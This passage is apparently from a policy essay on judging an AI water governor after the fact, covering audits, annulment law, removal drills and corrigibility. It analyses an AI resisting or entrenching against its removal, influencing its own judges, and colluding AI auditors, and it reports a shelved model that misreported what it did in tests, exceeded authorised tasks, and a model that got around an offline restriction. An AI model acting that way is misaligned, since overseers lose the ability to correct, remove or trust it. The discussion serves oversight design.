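- Forecasts and objections from engineers who wrote them before seeing the AI's.
- The criteria that the judges are to use.

The archive can prove later that nobody has altered a file by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character of the file does. But this doesn't show that the file was truthful or complete to begin with. The engineers' forecasts are valuable because they record, from a source other than the AI, what informed people expected before anyone knew the outcome.

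With these records, the council could appoint two panels. One would read the sealed file, without learning what happened next, and judge whether the decision was reasonable. The other would know the outcome and investigate its causes. If the first panel approved a decision that the second blamed for a disaster, either the region was unlucky or the file had left something out, so the investigators would check it for omissions. Keeping the outcome from the first panel would be easy for a decision about one pumping station but nearly impossible for a drought that everyone remembers, unless the panel came from far away.

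### Athens and the Spanish empire

Governments have long judged officials after their term. In the fourth century BC, Athenian officials, who mostly served for a year, had to pass an examination called the *euthynai* when they left office. Ten accountants, chosen by lot, checked an official's handling of public money and brought him before a jury of about 500 citizens, even if they found nothing wrong. For a few days afterwards, examiners sat in the marketplace, where any citizen could hand them a written complaint about the official's conduct. Until he passed, he could not leave the country or give away his property.

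If the jury convicted an official of theft or bribery, he had to pay ten times what he had taken. This fine makes theft unprofitable if the accountants catch at least one case in ten. Becker and Stigler made a similar calculation about corrupt police officers.

Political rivals also used the examination to attack each other. In 343 BC the orator Demosthenes prosecuted Aeschines over an embassy to Philip of Macedon on which both men had served three years earlier. The peace they had helped to negotiate had since gone badly for Athens, which made it easier to claim that Aeschines had been bribed to give treacherous advice. The jury narrowly acquitted him.

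In the Spanish empire's *juicio de residencia*, a departing governor had to remain in his district while a judge examined his term. The judge first put a prepared list of questions to witnesses in secret, then heard claims in public from anyone who wanted to bring one. Penalties included fines and bans from office. The Council of the Indies in Spain reviewed cases against the most senior officials. Many officials had to provide a bond before taking office. From 1667, an inquiry into a viceroy had to finish within six months.

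The judge was often the governor's successor. He might be hostile to the man he had replaced, but he also knew that his own successor would judge him in a few years, which gave him a reason to be lenient. Some judges took bribes, and witnesses could be afraid of a governor's friends. Verdicts could also be delayed. The residencia of Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, began in 1526, and its first judge died within weeks. Cortés died in 1547 without a final verdict.

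Both procedures dealt mainly with theft, bribery and abuse of power, and both were supposed to begin as soon as the official left office. They offer useful precedents for who should judge, for example people chosen by lot, and for letting any resident bring a complaint, but almost none for deciding ten years later whether a policy was good.

### What random audits did in Brazil

Brazil provides much better evidence on whether outside judges change officials' behaviour. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the findings. Because the lottery determined the place and time of each audit, economists could compare municipalities that were otherwise similar.

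Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audit results came out before the October 2004 elections with those whose results came out afterwards. Among mayors with two recorded cases of corruption, earlier publication lowered the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. Where a local radio station could spread the news, the drop was about 11 points. Radio also made mayors with clean reports more likely to win.

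In a second study in 2011, Ferraz and Finan used the audits to measure corruption itself. Mayors who could still run for another term misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not. This fits the other evidence on term limits. The two groups may also have differed in experience or ability, though Ferraz and Finan tried to account for this.

Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) then asked whether an audit changed what a municipality did later. The lottery had picked some municipalities more than once, so they compared those that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

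An 8% reduction is real but modest, and the audits may also have done harm. Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros found that the programme reduced both corruption in health spending and the spending itself, and that some measures, such as the number of hospital beds, got worse. Officials who fear an audit may find it safest to buy nothing. The water AI could similarly respond to an ex ante standard by choosing whatever is easiest to defend on paper.

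The Brazilian auditors looked for rigged tenders and missing money in recent accounts. Their results support random checks by outsiders who don't depend on the people they check, but the results cannot show whether a verdict on policy after ten years would have any effect.

### Auditors who face an audit of their own

Spanish judges had little to lose from a lenient verdict. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* (2025), the philosopher Tyler John tries to fix this problem by having later auditors evaluate the judges. He proposes an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who would serve for three to five years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. About 30 years later, another assembly would set the first assembly's pension bonuses according to how well its policies had served the future. In a shorter version of the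 proposal, *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John favours choosing members under 40 because they are more likely to live long enough to enjoy the bonus.

The second assembly's bonus would depend on a third, which would consider both the second's policies and how well it had judged the first. Members who served in 2030 would therefore want to satisfy the auditors of 2060, who would want to satisfy those of 2090, and so on. This could lead every assembly to think well beyond 30 years ahead.

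Charlotte Siegmann, an economist, works out in an appendix when this would hold together. Her model has these quantities:

- C is the personal cost to a policymaker of choosing the long-term policy.
- R_D is the bonus for choosing it.
- R_R is the bonus for having judged the previous generation properly.
- γ is the benefit that auditors get from giving their predecessors €1, for instance because they enjoy being generous.
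- δ is the share of a future bonus's value that people lose to impatience, the chance of dying first and the chance that someone repeals the scheme. A promise of €1 in 30 years is therefore worth 1 − δ today.

A policymaker chooses the long-term policy if the bonus is worth at least what the choice costs, so (1 − δ) × R_D must be at least C. Auditors refuse an undeserved bonus if they gain less by giving it than they would lose by judging badly:

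γ × R_D < (1 − δ) × R_R

But the threat to withhold R_R is only credible if the next auditors are willing to carry it out, and they face the same temptation. For them the condition is γ × R_R < (1 − δ) × R_R, which simplifies to

γ < 1 − δ

Suppose that members discount future money by 3% a year, so that a bonus due in 30 years is worth 41% of its value to them now. Suppose also that they have an 80% chance of living to receive it and that the scheme has a 60% chance of lasting. Multiplying the three percentages gives 1 − δ of about 0.2. Auditors must then get less than 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving a predecessor €1. John thinks this is realistic, because people generally value their own money several times more than a stranger's.

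If the long-term policy costs a policymaker the equivalent of €10,000, R_D has to be at least €50,000. If γ is 0.1, R_R has to be just over €25,000. If γ were 0.5, perhaps because auditors were judging their friends, each generation would need a bonus 2.5 times the previous generation's to stay honest. After five generations, the bonus would be almost 100 times its original size.

The model also includes a chance that auditors can't tell what their predecessors did, in which case they pay the bonus anyway. If they can tell only half the time, R_D has to double to €100,000. Poor records therefore make honest judging more expensive, even if every auditor has the right motives.

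The chain could also have a known last auditor, who has no bonus to lose. If people expect that auditor to judge carelessly, the auditors just before have no reason to judge well, so the ones before them have none either, and so on back to the start of the chain. The scheme works only if each generation is confident enough that the last auditor will be fair and that every later generation will be confident of this too. John suggests publicly choosing people with a strong sense of justice, and notes that juries judge reasonably well without a bonus. He also expects people to be fairly strict with predecessors who failed them.

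With no known end, the scheme can support more than one stable pattern. Each generation might reward long-term policy because it expects the next to do so, or it might reward its predecessors whatever they did because it expects the same favour. The second pattern was also the residencia's problem, and the condition on γ does not rule it out. John expects the first to win because members will take their official duty seriously, because it is the only pattern anyone will explain to them, and because voters would repeal a scheme that was plainly rewarding short-sighted policies.

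A result from economics gives reason for caution about the first two. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous one and can either report wrongdoing or take money to hide it. To prevent such deals, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person would face. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations. Deterring this requires an even larger penalty for false accusations, which in turn requires an even larger reward for the next monitor. If investigations sometimes miss real wrongdoing, truthful monitoring is impossible unless the rewards grow without limit.

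The result assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can always make a deal. Neither assumption fits John's assemblies perfectly. A lottery will choose the auditors of 2060, so nobody could bribe them in advance, but the retired members of 2030 could still approach them once they are chosen. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, and John's first argument relies on that too. John acknowledges that nobody has tried anything like his scheme, so it is hard to know how much ethical motivation is enough.

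A water council could copy the structure by having one panel judge the AI in the tenth year and another judge the panel in the twentieth. This would give the first panel a reason to be careful, but it would not help much if that panel was badly informed.

### When the AI has shaped its judges

A banker can lobby the board that judges her, but the water AI could have more influence over what its judges believe and value. Over ten years, it might draft the council's papers, answer residents' questions, help train new engineers and recommend which measurements to keep. By the time of the verdict, the judges might sincerely believe that a major failure every few years is normal, and they might have come to care more about low bills than about reliable pipes.

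A learning system can raise its score by changing the people who supply its data, even without planning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) studies this effect. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can learn its users' tastes, but it will also score well if users become more predictable or if the unpredictable ones leave.

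The researchers built a simple simulation in which users' interests shifted towards what they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. They trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others with an extra outer loop, which compared several recommenders over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. Strong versions of the outer loop produced higher scores partly by changing the users more. The incentive to change users was already present, but recommenders trained only on the next click mostly did not exploit it.

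A council that keeps whichever AI systems receive good verdicts is running an outer loop of this kind. Suppose it tries systems in ten regions and one happens to write reassuring reports, so that residents there expect less from their water supply. After ten years that system is more likely to get a good verdict than an equally competent one whose reports were blunt. Copying the winner would spread the habit, even if no system had ever tried to influence anyone. (MONA removes the reward for long plans within training, but it doesn't stop a council from selecting systems in this way.)

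The simulated users were very simple, so the experiment shows that the incentive can matter but not how strong it would be in a real region. There is some direct evidence that AI help can shift people's views. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it. The researchers measured opinions straight after the task, so the study is weak evidence about effects over ten years, though an AI governor would have that long to repeat the influence.

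The judges might also be unable to evaluate the AI because it is much more capable than they are. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost divides accountability into three parts: people can see what an institution is doing, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if it does badly.

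Rost argues that, for a central bank, each part can make up for weakness in another. The bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators with their own economists can question its governor and see whether inflation is on target, and politicians can replace the governor when the term ends. With a vastly more capable AI, all three parts would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI's work for themselves. They could not follow its reasoning, test its explanations or be sure their sanctions would work.

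A long record doesn't solve this problem for Rost. Judging a record means comparing what happened with what would have happened under someone else, and the AI's own decisions may have changed the region so much that nobody can make the comparison. A very capable AI could also predict and influence the measures the judges would use. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those measures still tracked anything people cared about, in which case the judges would lack the ability to choose better ones.

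Rost describes a system that exceeds people and institutions across most of government, and the water AI doesn't need to be nearly that capable. Residents don't have to understand hydraulics to notice that they have no water, and a council can dismiss a system even if it can't follow the system's reasoning. Rost himself considers sanctions the most workable of the three parts, and suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. His argument is weakest for a burst main, where the harm is obvious, and much stronger for the rejected pipeline, because the council could easily depend on the AI to tell it how likely the drought had been.

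### Archives, outsiders and other AIs

A separate archive is the easiest protection to arrange. In John's assembly, independent archivists with no political role would record decisions and deliberations and track slow trends for later auditors. Lagunoff (2002) gives a theoretical reason for such an archive in *Credible Communication in Dynastic Government*. In his model, each government learns about past policy only from its predecessors' own reports, which gives each an incentive to spend in a way that suits only its own term. But he is cautious about the popular remedy of giving the audit to a body outside the executive, so a council should not assume that an outside archive will solve the problem.

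An archive preserves what the AI knew in its second year, including evidence everyone has since forgotten, but it can't keep the judges' priorities from changing. If they now care mainly about low bills, they may read an accurate record of neglected pipes and approve of the neglect.

Judges from a region where the AI has never governed would bring different information and priorities. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar idea, called context swapping, as a remedy. They moved learning systems between environments during training, so that each system faced the consequences of another's actions instead of its own. In their simplest tests, this removed the incentive to change the environment. A council could bring in judges from other regions even though it couldn't exchange its water system every week.

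Who chooses and pays outside evaluators can affect how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and someone else checked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. If the water council had praised its own AI for ten years and then chose and paid an outside panel to evaluate it, the panel would have much the same conflict of interest as the auditors whom the factories hired.

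A harder weakness to fix is that outsiders may not share the residents' values. After ten years, residents might prefer lower bills and occasional failures because the AI's reports had lowered their expectations, or because they had changed their minds after thinking about it. A judge who held the AI to the first year's priorities would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The judges could at least give separate verdicts using the criteria sealed at the start and the current ones. If the AI passed only under the current criteria, they should find out who had proposed the changes.

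Outside regions might also rely on the same AI model, or on briefings from it. If a few developers supply most governments, judges with no exposure to the system could become hard to find.

The remaining option is to have other AI systems audit the governor. They could read ten years of logs in a few days and might be able to follow reasoning that no human panel could. Rost thinks a workable design would probably need several systems checking one another, although this wouldn't let citizens understand the reasons for a decision or give them real power to contest it.

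Several auditors are much less useful if they share blind spots. Suppose each of three systems has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, there is a 0.8% chance that all three miss it. If half of each system's errors come from a shared weakness, the chance is about 10%. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Using auditors from different developers would therefore help, but probably less than if their errors were independent.

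AI auditors could also make deals with the system they are judging, or with one another, so the council would need a way to check them. It could plant known faults in old records and see which auditors reported them, much as the Gujarat experiment checked pollution readings. The council could then use the auditors to find evidence and leave the verdict to people. If an auditor found log entries from the second year showing that the governor discarded a corrosion report, the judges could read those entries themselves and send an engineer to dig up the pipe.

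## Withdrawing authority after the fact

A bank can set aside £468,000 of a lender's bonus in shares while she goes on lending. If it later cancels the shares, it is in the same position as if it had never awarded them. But the council can't withhold control of the pipes from the water AI and still judge how well it runs them. By the time the council reaches a verdict, the AI will have signed contracts, issued permits, and replaced the pipes or left them to rot.

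If the council takes back control of the pipes, it regains the right to make future decisions but doesn't undo the AI's earlier ones. It can therefore defer only authority that the AI doesn't have yet, such as control of the sewers.

### Four responses to a bad verdict

After a verdict against the AI, the council could refuse it the next grant of authority, end its current authority, annul some of its past decisions, or disqualify its successors and related systems.

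Refusing the next grant of authority is malus, and it needs the least evidence. Nobody has yet made plans that depend on the AI running the sewers, so the council can refuse because results are poor or because it isn't sure. Refusing keeps a bad system from doing harm in a second area but leaves it in charge of the first. A council might also refuse merely because that is much less embarrassing than dismissing a system it has praised for ten years.

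Ending the AI's current authority needs stronger grounds, such as falsified records or failures that an inquiry traces to its decisions. Dismissal prevents further bad decisions, but earlier ones can continue to cause damage. In the water example, the chance of a major failure has reached 16% by the tenth year. Suppose the council then dismisses the AI, restores full maintenance, and does enough extra work to lower that chance by two percentage points a year. The chance takes seven years to return to the normal 2%, and the extra failures expected during that time cost €126 million. Dismissing the AI after five years would have reduced that cost to €6 million.

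Annulment is the only one of the four responses that applies to past decisions. It normally requires a legal defect in the decision, such as a lack of legal power to make it or a bribe. It can cancel a debt or a permit, but it can't restore a drained reservoir. Much of the loss it causes may fall on people who dealt with the AI in good faith.

Disqualification makes sense if other systems probably share the fault, for instance because the same developer trained them on the same data. It is a precaution, not a punishment for the model that made the decision, which the operator may have retired years ago. American federal agencies do something similar when they *debar* a contractor, usually for up to three years. They are supposed to do this to protect the government rather than to punish. They can extend the ban to affiliated companies, but existing contracts can usually continue.

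A ban that extends to related AI systems would have to define what counts as related. If it went by product name, a developer could escape it by renaming the model. If it covered everything the developer had trained, it could remove good systems from other regions and leave governments with few other suppliers. A ban based on shared training data and methods would be more sensible, provided the developer could end it by showing that it had found and fixed the cause of the problem.

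### When courts undo official acts

In the 1980s the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham made hundreds of interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on interest rates. It was largely betting that rates would fall, but they rose. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that councils had never had the power to make such deals, so the contracts were void from the start, as were similar ones made by dozens of other councils.

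The ruling spared local taxpayers large losses, but the banks had relied on contracts they thought were valid, and it took years to sort out who owed what. Westdeutsche Landesbank, a German bank, had paid the borough of Islington £2.5 million in 1987 and received about £1.35 million before the payments stopped. The dispute reached the House of Lords in 1996, and the bank recovered the difference with only simple interest.

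The European Court of Justice was gentler when it annulled a directive on students in 1992. The directive, adopted in 1990, gave students the right to live in another member state while they studied there. The European Parliament complained that ministers had adopted it under the wrong article of the treaty, and the court agreed. Students who had already moved abroad could have lost their right to stay because of this procedural mistake, so the court kept the directive's effects in force until ministers replaced it in 1993.

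Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now contains this power. The court must declare an unlawful act void, but it can let some of the act's effects stand if it considers that necessary. Courts in England and Wales gained a comparable power in 2022, when Parliament let them delay quashing an unlawful decision or quash it only for the future.

Common-law countries also have the *de facto officer doctrine*. If someone appears to hold an office lawfully and the public deals with them on that basis, their acts can remain valid even if a court later finds a flaw in their appointment. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had appointed members of the Federal Election Commission unconstitutionally, but it left the commission's past acts in place so that candidates could still rely on its earlier rulings.

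The de facto officer doctrine might not cover an AI. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), an investor held bonds that a Tennessee county board had issued to help finance a railway. The law creating the board was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that doesn't exist, so the bonds were worthless. Many American state courts have since been less strict. But if a country made an AI a minister, and a court later held that only a natural person could be one, a contractor might be unable to enforce an agreement the AI had made.

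The Albanian Constitutional Court's view that authority never leaves the official would give the contractor more protection. A contract would then be the official's act and would remain valid even if the AI that recommended it proved incompetent. A law could make this explicit by naming the official and stating that third parties may rely on the decisions.

### Bad decisions are usually lawful

Annulment has a more basic limitation as a remedy for bad government, because courts generally don't annul a decision for being unwise. The business judgment rule makes them especially unwilling to do so for company directors. Hammersmith had no power to make swaps, but the water AI had the power to set the maintenance budget and used it badly.

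Legal challenges to official decisions often have short deadlines. An action to annul an EU act normally has to begin within two months. In England, an application for judicial review must be made promptly, usually within three months. These deadlines exist so that people can build a house or hire staff without worrying that someone will reopen the decision they relied on. A deferred evaluation that reached its verdict in the tenth year would come almost a decade after these deadlines had expired.

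Some laws do reach back that far. The European Commission can order a government to recover illegal state aid for up to ten years. In September 2024, the EU's highest court upheld the Commission's order that Ireland recover €13 billion from Apple, because Irish tax rulings from 1991 and 2007 had given the company an unlawful advantage. Apple had paid its taxes as Irish officials told it to, but the EU required repayment anyway because otherwise governments could give companies illegal aid and let them keep it. The Commission had a legal rule to apply, though, and it was recovering money, which is fairly easy to return. A finding that an AI governed short-sightedly involves no such rule and nothing so easy to return.

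A government could pass a law making all of an AI's decisions provisional for ten years. Residents and companies would then have to plan around the chance of annulment. Suppose a company bidding to build a treatment works thinks there is a 10% chance that annulment will cost it €10 million. It will add about €1 million to its price, and the region will pay that whether the AI turns out to be good or bad.

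### Contracts, permits and pipes

The sensible legal response to a bad verdict depends on what the AI has left behind.

Suppose in its second year the water AI signed a 15-year leak-detection contract with a company. In the tenth year an inquiry finds that the sensors are poor and the price is too high. If the AI had power to sign, the contract is valid, and the council can leave only on the terms the contract provides. The council should therefore have insisted at the start on a right to leave soon after the verdict, with an agreed formula for compensation. If the company had bribed an official to steer the AI towards it, the council would have a much better case for annulment and less reason to protect the company.

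After the swaps case, banks and contractors worried that other long contracts with British councils might also prove void. In 1997 Parliament let councils certify that certain long-term contracts were within their powers. The contractor can rely on the certificate, and if a court nevertheless sets the contract aside after judicial review or an audit, the agreed compensation terms still apply. A council with an AI governor could use the same arrangement, so that courts could correct unlawful decisions without making innocent companies bear the whole cost.

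Permits are harder to withdraw because their holders often spend far more in reliance on them than the council received. Suppose the AI let a bottling company draw groundwater, and the company built a €40 million plant. German administrative law has a useful compromise for unlawful permits. The authority can withdraw one, but must normally compensate a holder who reasonably relied on it, and must act within a year of learning the relevant facts. A holder who lied to get the permit can't claim that protection. If the permit was lawful but the aquifer is now falling, the council would usually do better to reduce future pumping than to declare that the company never had a right to the water.

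Annulment is almost useless for the pipes. The AI's worst decision was to cancel replacements, and annulling that decision in the tenth year would not install the missing pipes. The same is true of other harmful omissions, such as failing to train engineers. The council can only pay for the missing work and, if the contract allows, recover some of the cost from the developer.

### Keeping removal possible

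Dismissing the AI could also do harm if nobody could take over. Rost argues that the power to override a system must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities those institutions lack. The council fails this test if it has the legal right to switch off the water AI but needs the AI's help to find out which pumps would then stop. Rost also requires that the rest of government keep working if the AI fails or has to be switched off.

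The technical part of withdrawing an AI's authority over a water network is manageable. The council should hold the master passwords, not the AI or its developer. The valves should have manual controls, and a separate system should be able to cut the AI's access without its cooperation. The Albanian court similarly required that institutions be able to suspend Diella, but a court order won't help if the only working copy of the network map is inside the AI.

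It is hard to keep people who can do a job after an AI has taken it over. One argument for trying is that the handoff may be temporary. AIs might hand decisions back, or people might want them back because human judgment is safer in some respects. For example, someone who steals a copy of an AI can run it thousands of times to learn how to manipulate it, but can't do that with a human mayor. If a return to human control is reasonably likely, it would be reckless to dismantle the institutions that would have to resume it.

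An institution can stay open and still lose the ability to govern. Suppose the council keeps twelve engineers to review the AI's plans, but they no longer make plans, set priorities, or answer for the results during a flood. People learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it, and an authority is likely to hand over the most time-consuming decisions first, which are also the ones that taught engineers the most. After ten years, the engineers might still write sensible comments on the plans but be unable to run the network for a week.

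The decline would be easy to miss, especially if the AI was doing well, because nothing would test the engineers' skills. Aviation regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem. In 2013 America's Federal Aviation Administration, worried that reliance on autopilots could weaken pilots' skills, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The water council could similarly have its engineers run one district without the AI for a month each year, and the whole network for a few days. Management would be worse during those days, but the council would find out whether it could still dismiss the AI.

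### Limits on decisions that can't be undone

The council can also make removal easier by limiting what the AI does while its authority is provisional. The council might require human approval before the AI sells land, destroys records, dismisses experienced staff, removes manual controls, or signs a contract that runs past the next verdict and has no break clause.

Developers already give AI systems similar instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. This is a sensible default for office work. However, the model may not follow a prompt, so a council would want controls that the AI can't bypass, such as a bank that rejects large payments unless an official has approved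 them.

A rule about individual decisions would still miss the maintenance cut. Each year's deferral is easy to reverse when the AI makes it, since the council can do €10 million of extra work the following year. But after ten such decisions the backlog is €100 million, and the region may not have enough crews to clear it for years. The council would therefore need a limit on the total, such as a rule that returns control of the budget to people once the backlog passes €20 million. The backlog would pass that limit in the third year, before the risk had begun to rise.

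These limits make the AI's record less informative about the decisions that matter most. A water authority could hardly build a dam without doing something irreversible. If people approve every dam and the AI decides everything else, ten years of good results are good evidence that it can schedule repairs but only weak evidence that it should choose which valley to flood. The council could have the AI make a sealed recommendation on each dam and later compare it with what happened, though the council would never see how the rejected dams would have turned out.

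### Whether people should be able to take authority back

So far the council has wanted to keep its power of removal. Some people doubt that a whole society would be wise to keep such a power. In a September 2026 podcast, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discussed whether a handoff should be reversible or whether to "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew bind him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

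The podcast's guest, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had argued in his June essay that an early handoff should ideally be reversible. He wanted a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, for people to retake control. He also thought AIs should be trained to worry about locking in their values.

The same essay also offers support for the opposite case, for a handoff that nobody could reverse. It argues that the moral errors AIs could correct would tend to be ones people are unwilling to correct, because people have already made the changes they find easy. If so, voters would be most likely to take back control when the AI was making an unpopular but correct decision. In the water example, residents might dismiss a careful AI for raising bills to replace pipes that had not yet burst. An irreversible handoff would protect the AI from this kind of short-termism.

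If a council bound itself in advance not to withdraw an AI's authority, it would also protect an AI that was wrong. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the song would do to him and that the danger would pass once the ship had sailed by. A council appointing an AI doesn't know which of its own future objections will be foolish, and a deferred verdict is meant to use evidence that the council doesn't have on the day of the appointment. Until people have very good independent evidence of an AI's judgment, the case for letting the council withdraw authority seems much stronger than the case for preventing it.

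Adelstein's subtler defence of early handoff is that leaving power with people can also be irreversible, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He therefore doubts that keeping power with people, who may later hand it to AIs, is clearly safer than giving it to AIs, who may later hand it back. But the two transfers may not be equally easy. People can hand over power later whether or not an AI agrees, but once they have done so they may need the AI's cooperation to get it back, particularly if the trust handoff has gone far.

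His preferred routes differ in this respect too. One is to give AIs political rights, so that they eventually make most decisions by outnumbering people. Reversing that would mean taking the vote away from a majority, a much graver step than ending a council's contract with a supplier.

A constitutional convention would also be too slow if the AI running a water system started falsifying pressure readings. The council would need a quick power to suspend the AI, perhaps held by two or three officials, and a slower procedure for deciding whether to remove it permanently. Having each suspension expire automatically after a short time would stop those officials from using it as a permanent removal.

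### Ending authority by default

Ancient Rome let the Senate appoint a dictator in an emergency, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing order. In 458 BC, by tradition, Cincinnatus took the post, won the war within sixteen days and resigned, but by 44 BC Julius Caesar was dictator for life. Rost uses the case of Cincinnatus to show that such an office was safe because the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Rost also cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that such arrangements tend to have stronger mechanisms for granting power than for getting it back.

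The fixed term is the easiest part for a council to copy, and it matches Rost's condition that any very capable AI in government should need periodic reauthorisation. If the water AI's authority ends in the tenth year unless the council renews it, its supporters have to win a vote, rather than critics trying to remove a familiar system that everyone depends on. A council that couldn't agree on the verdict would then fall back on human control, assuming its engineers had kept in practice.

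Fixed terms become a formality if renewal is automatic. If it isn't, a good AI might lose its authority because of an unrelated political quarrel, and staff would have to prepare every ten years for a handover that usually didn't happen. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a water network, where a temporary return to human management would be expensive but survivable. They would be much more serious for an AI running something that people could no longer operate safely.

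### Why a threat of removal can backfire

If an AI minds losing authority, the threat of a verdict that withdraws its authority can deter it, but also gives it a reason to make itself hard to remove. It is difficult to get the deterrence without the temptation to resist.

Let D be how much the AI would lose by removal, in terms of whatever it values, and suppose the council dismisses it after any major failure within ten years. In the original example, a careful AI has an 18% chance of such a failure and one that cuts maintenance has a 55% chance. Cutting maintenance therefore costs the AI an expected

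0.55D − 0.18D = 0.37D

which is the deterrent. But a trick that made dismissal impossible would be worth 0.55D to the careless AI and 0.18D to the careful one. If the council doubles D, perhaps by putting more authority at stake, it doubles the deterrent and doubles the value of the trick. If D is zero, the AI has no reason to resist removal and no reason to fear the verdict either.

Even a well-meaning AI can have the 0.18D incentive, because it may expect the council to dismiss it for bad luck and replace it with something worse. It could also see entrenchment as good service. Replacing old manual valves with automatic ones, writing better software that only it understands, and cutting spending on idle engineers would all please the council for years and make the AI almost impossible to dismiss.

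AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction or shutdown even when it has incentives to resist. Rost doubts that anyone can currently guarantee corrigibility in a vastly more capable system. If the system accepts correction because its values are right, the developer must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. The alternative is a design that makes resistance impossible, and nobody has demonstrated one that would hold against something much cleverer than its designers.

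The water AI is an easier case because its physical controls can be simple and separate from it. The council could choose a system that is as indifferent as possible to its own removal. The verdict wouldn't deter such a system, but the council could still use the verdict to select better systems and hold the developer to its contract. I think this is the better option because deterrence may not work on software anyway, and relying on it would give the AI a reason to resist removal, the one remedy that protects residents if everything else fails.

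Overseers would still have to watch for unintended entrenchment. If ten regions try different systems and removal is hardest where the software is most tangled, the systems still in use after twenty years will include some that stayed because no one could remove them. Annual removal drills would help by showing how long removal takes and whether that time is growing.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

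Companies can also withdraw a system before anyone depends on it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex work with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done in tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

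Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper did not identify the evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would persist in things nobody had authorised.

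OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra was an example of the response, among the four, that refuses the next grant. The public had no contracts or permits that depended on the model, so OpenAI had nothing to annul, and customers lost only an upgrade they had never used. The decision also left related systems eligible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty days later, and that it had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

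Withdrawal can be even faster during training. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. By contrast, a council would need months to replace an AI that had run its water supply for a decade.

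OpenAI's safety explanation is more credible because the company gave up a planned release shortly before its annual developer conference, when it had an obvious commercial reason to go ahead. But OpenAI was judging its own product and decided what counted as good enough for the successor, and outsiders can't check either evaluation from what it told the press.

Prompt withdrawal was possible because the fault was misconduct, which testing revealed before release. An honest but short-sighted model could have passed both evaluations.

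## What the wait costs, and whether the verdict can be estimated early

While a council waits years to find out whether an AI is short-sighted, the region goes without whatever a good AI could have done with more authority.

Suppose the council hands the water AI one area at a time: leak repairs, then the mains, then the sewers, then the reservoirs. After each grant, the council waits four years for the effects to appear and spends a fifth year auditing them. The four stages take 20 years, so an AI that starts in 2027 gets its last verdict in 2047.

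Suppose also that a sound AI would save €5 million a year in each area. If it had all four areas from the start, it would save €400 million over the 20 years. Under the staged plan it would save €250 million, because it waits five years for the second area, ten for the third and fifteen for the fourth. The council's caution would therefore cost €150 million, and more if bad luck causes a major failure and sends a careful AI back a stage.

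The council could cut the total to 17 years by starting each new stage while the auditors are still checking the last one. But the AI would then hold authority for the first year of each new stage on the basis of unaudited results.

### A verdict on a model that has retired

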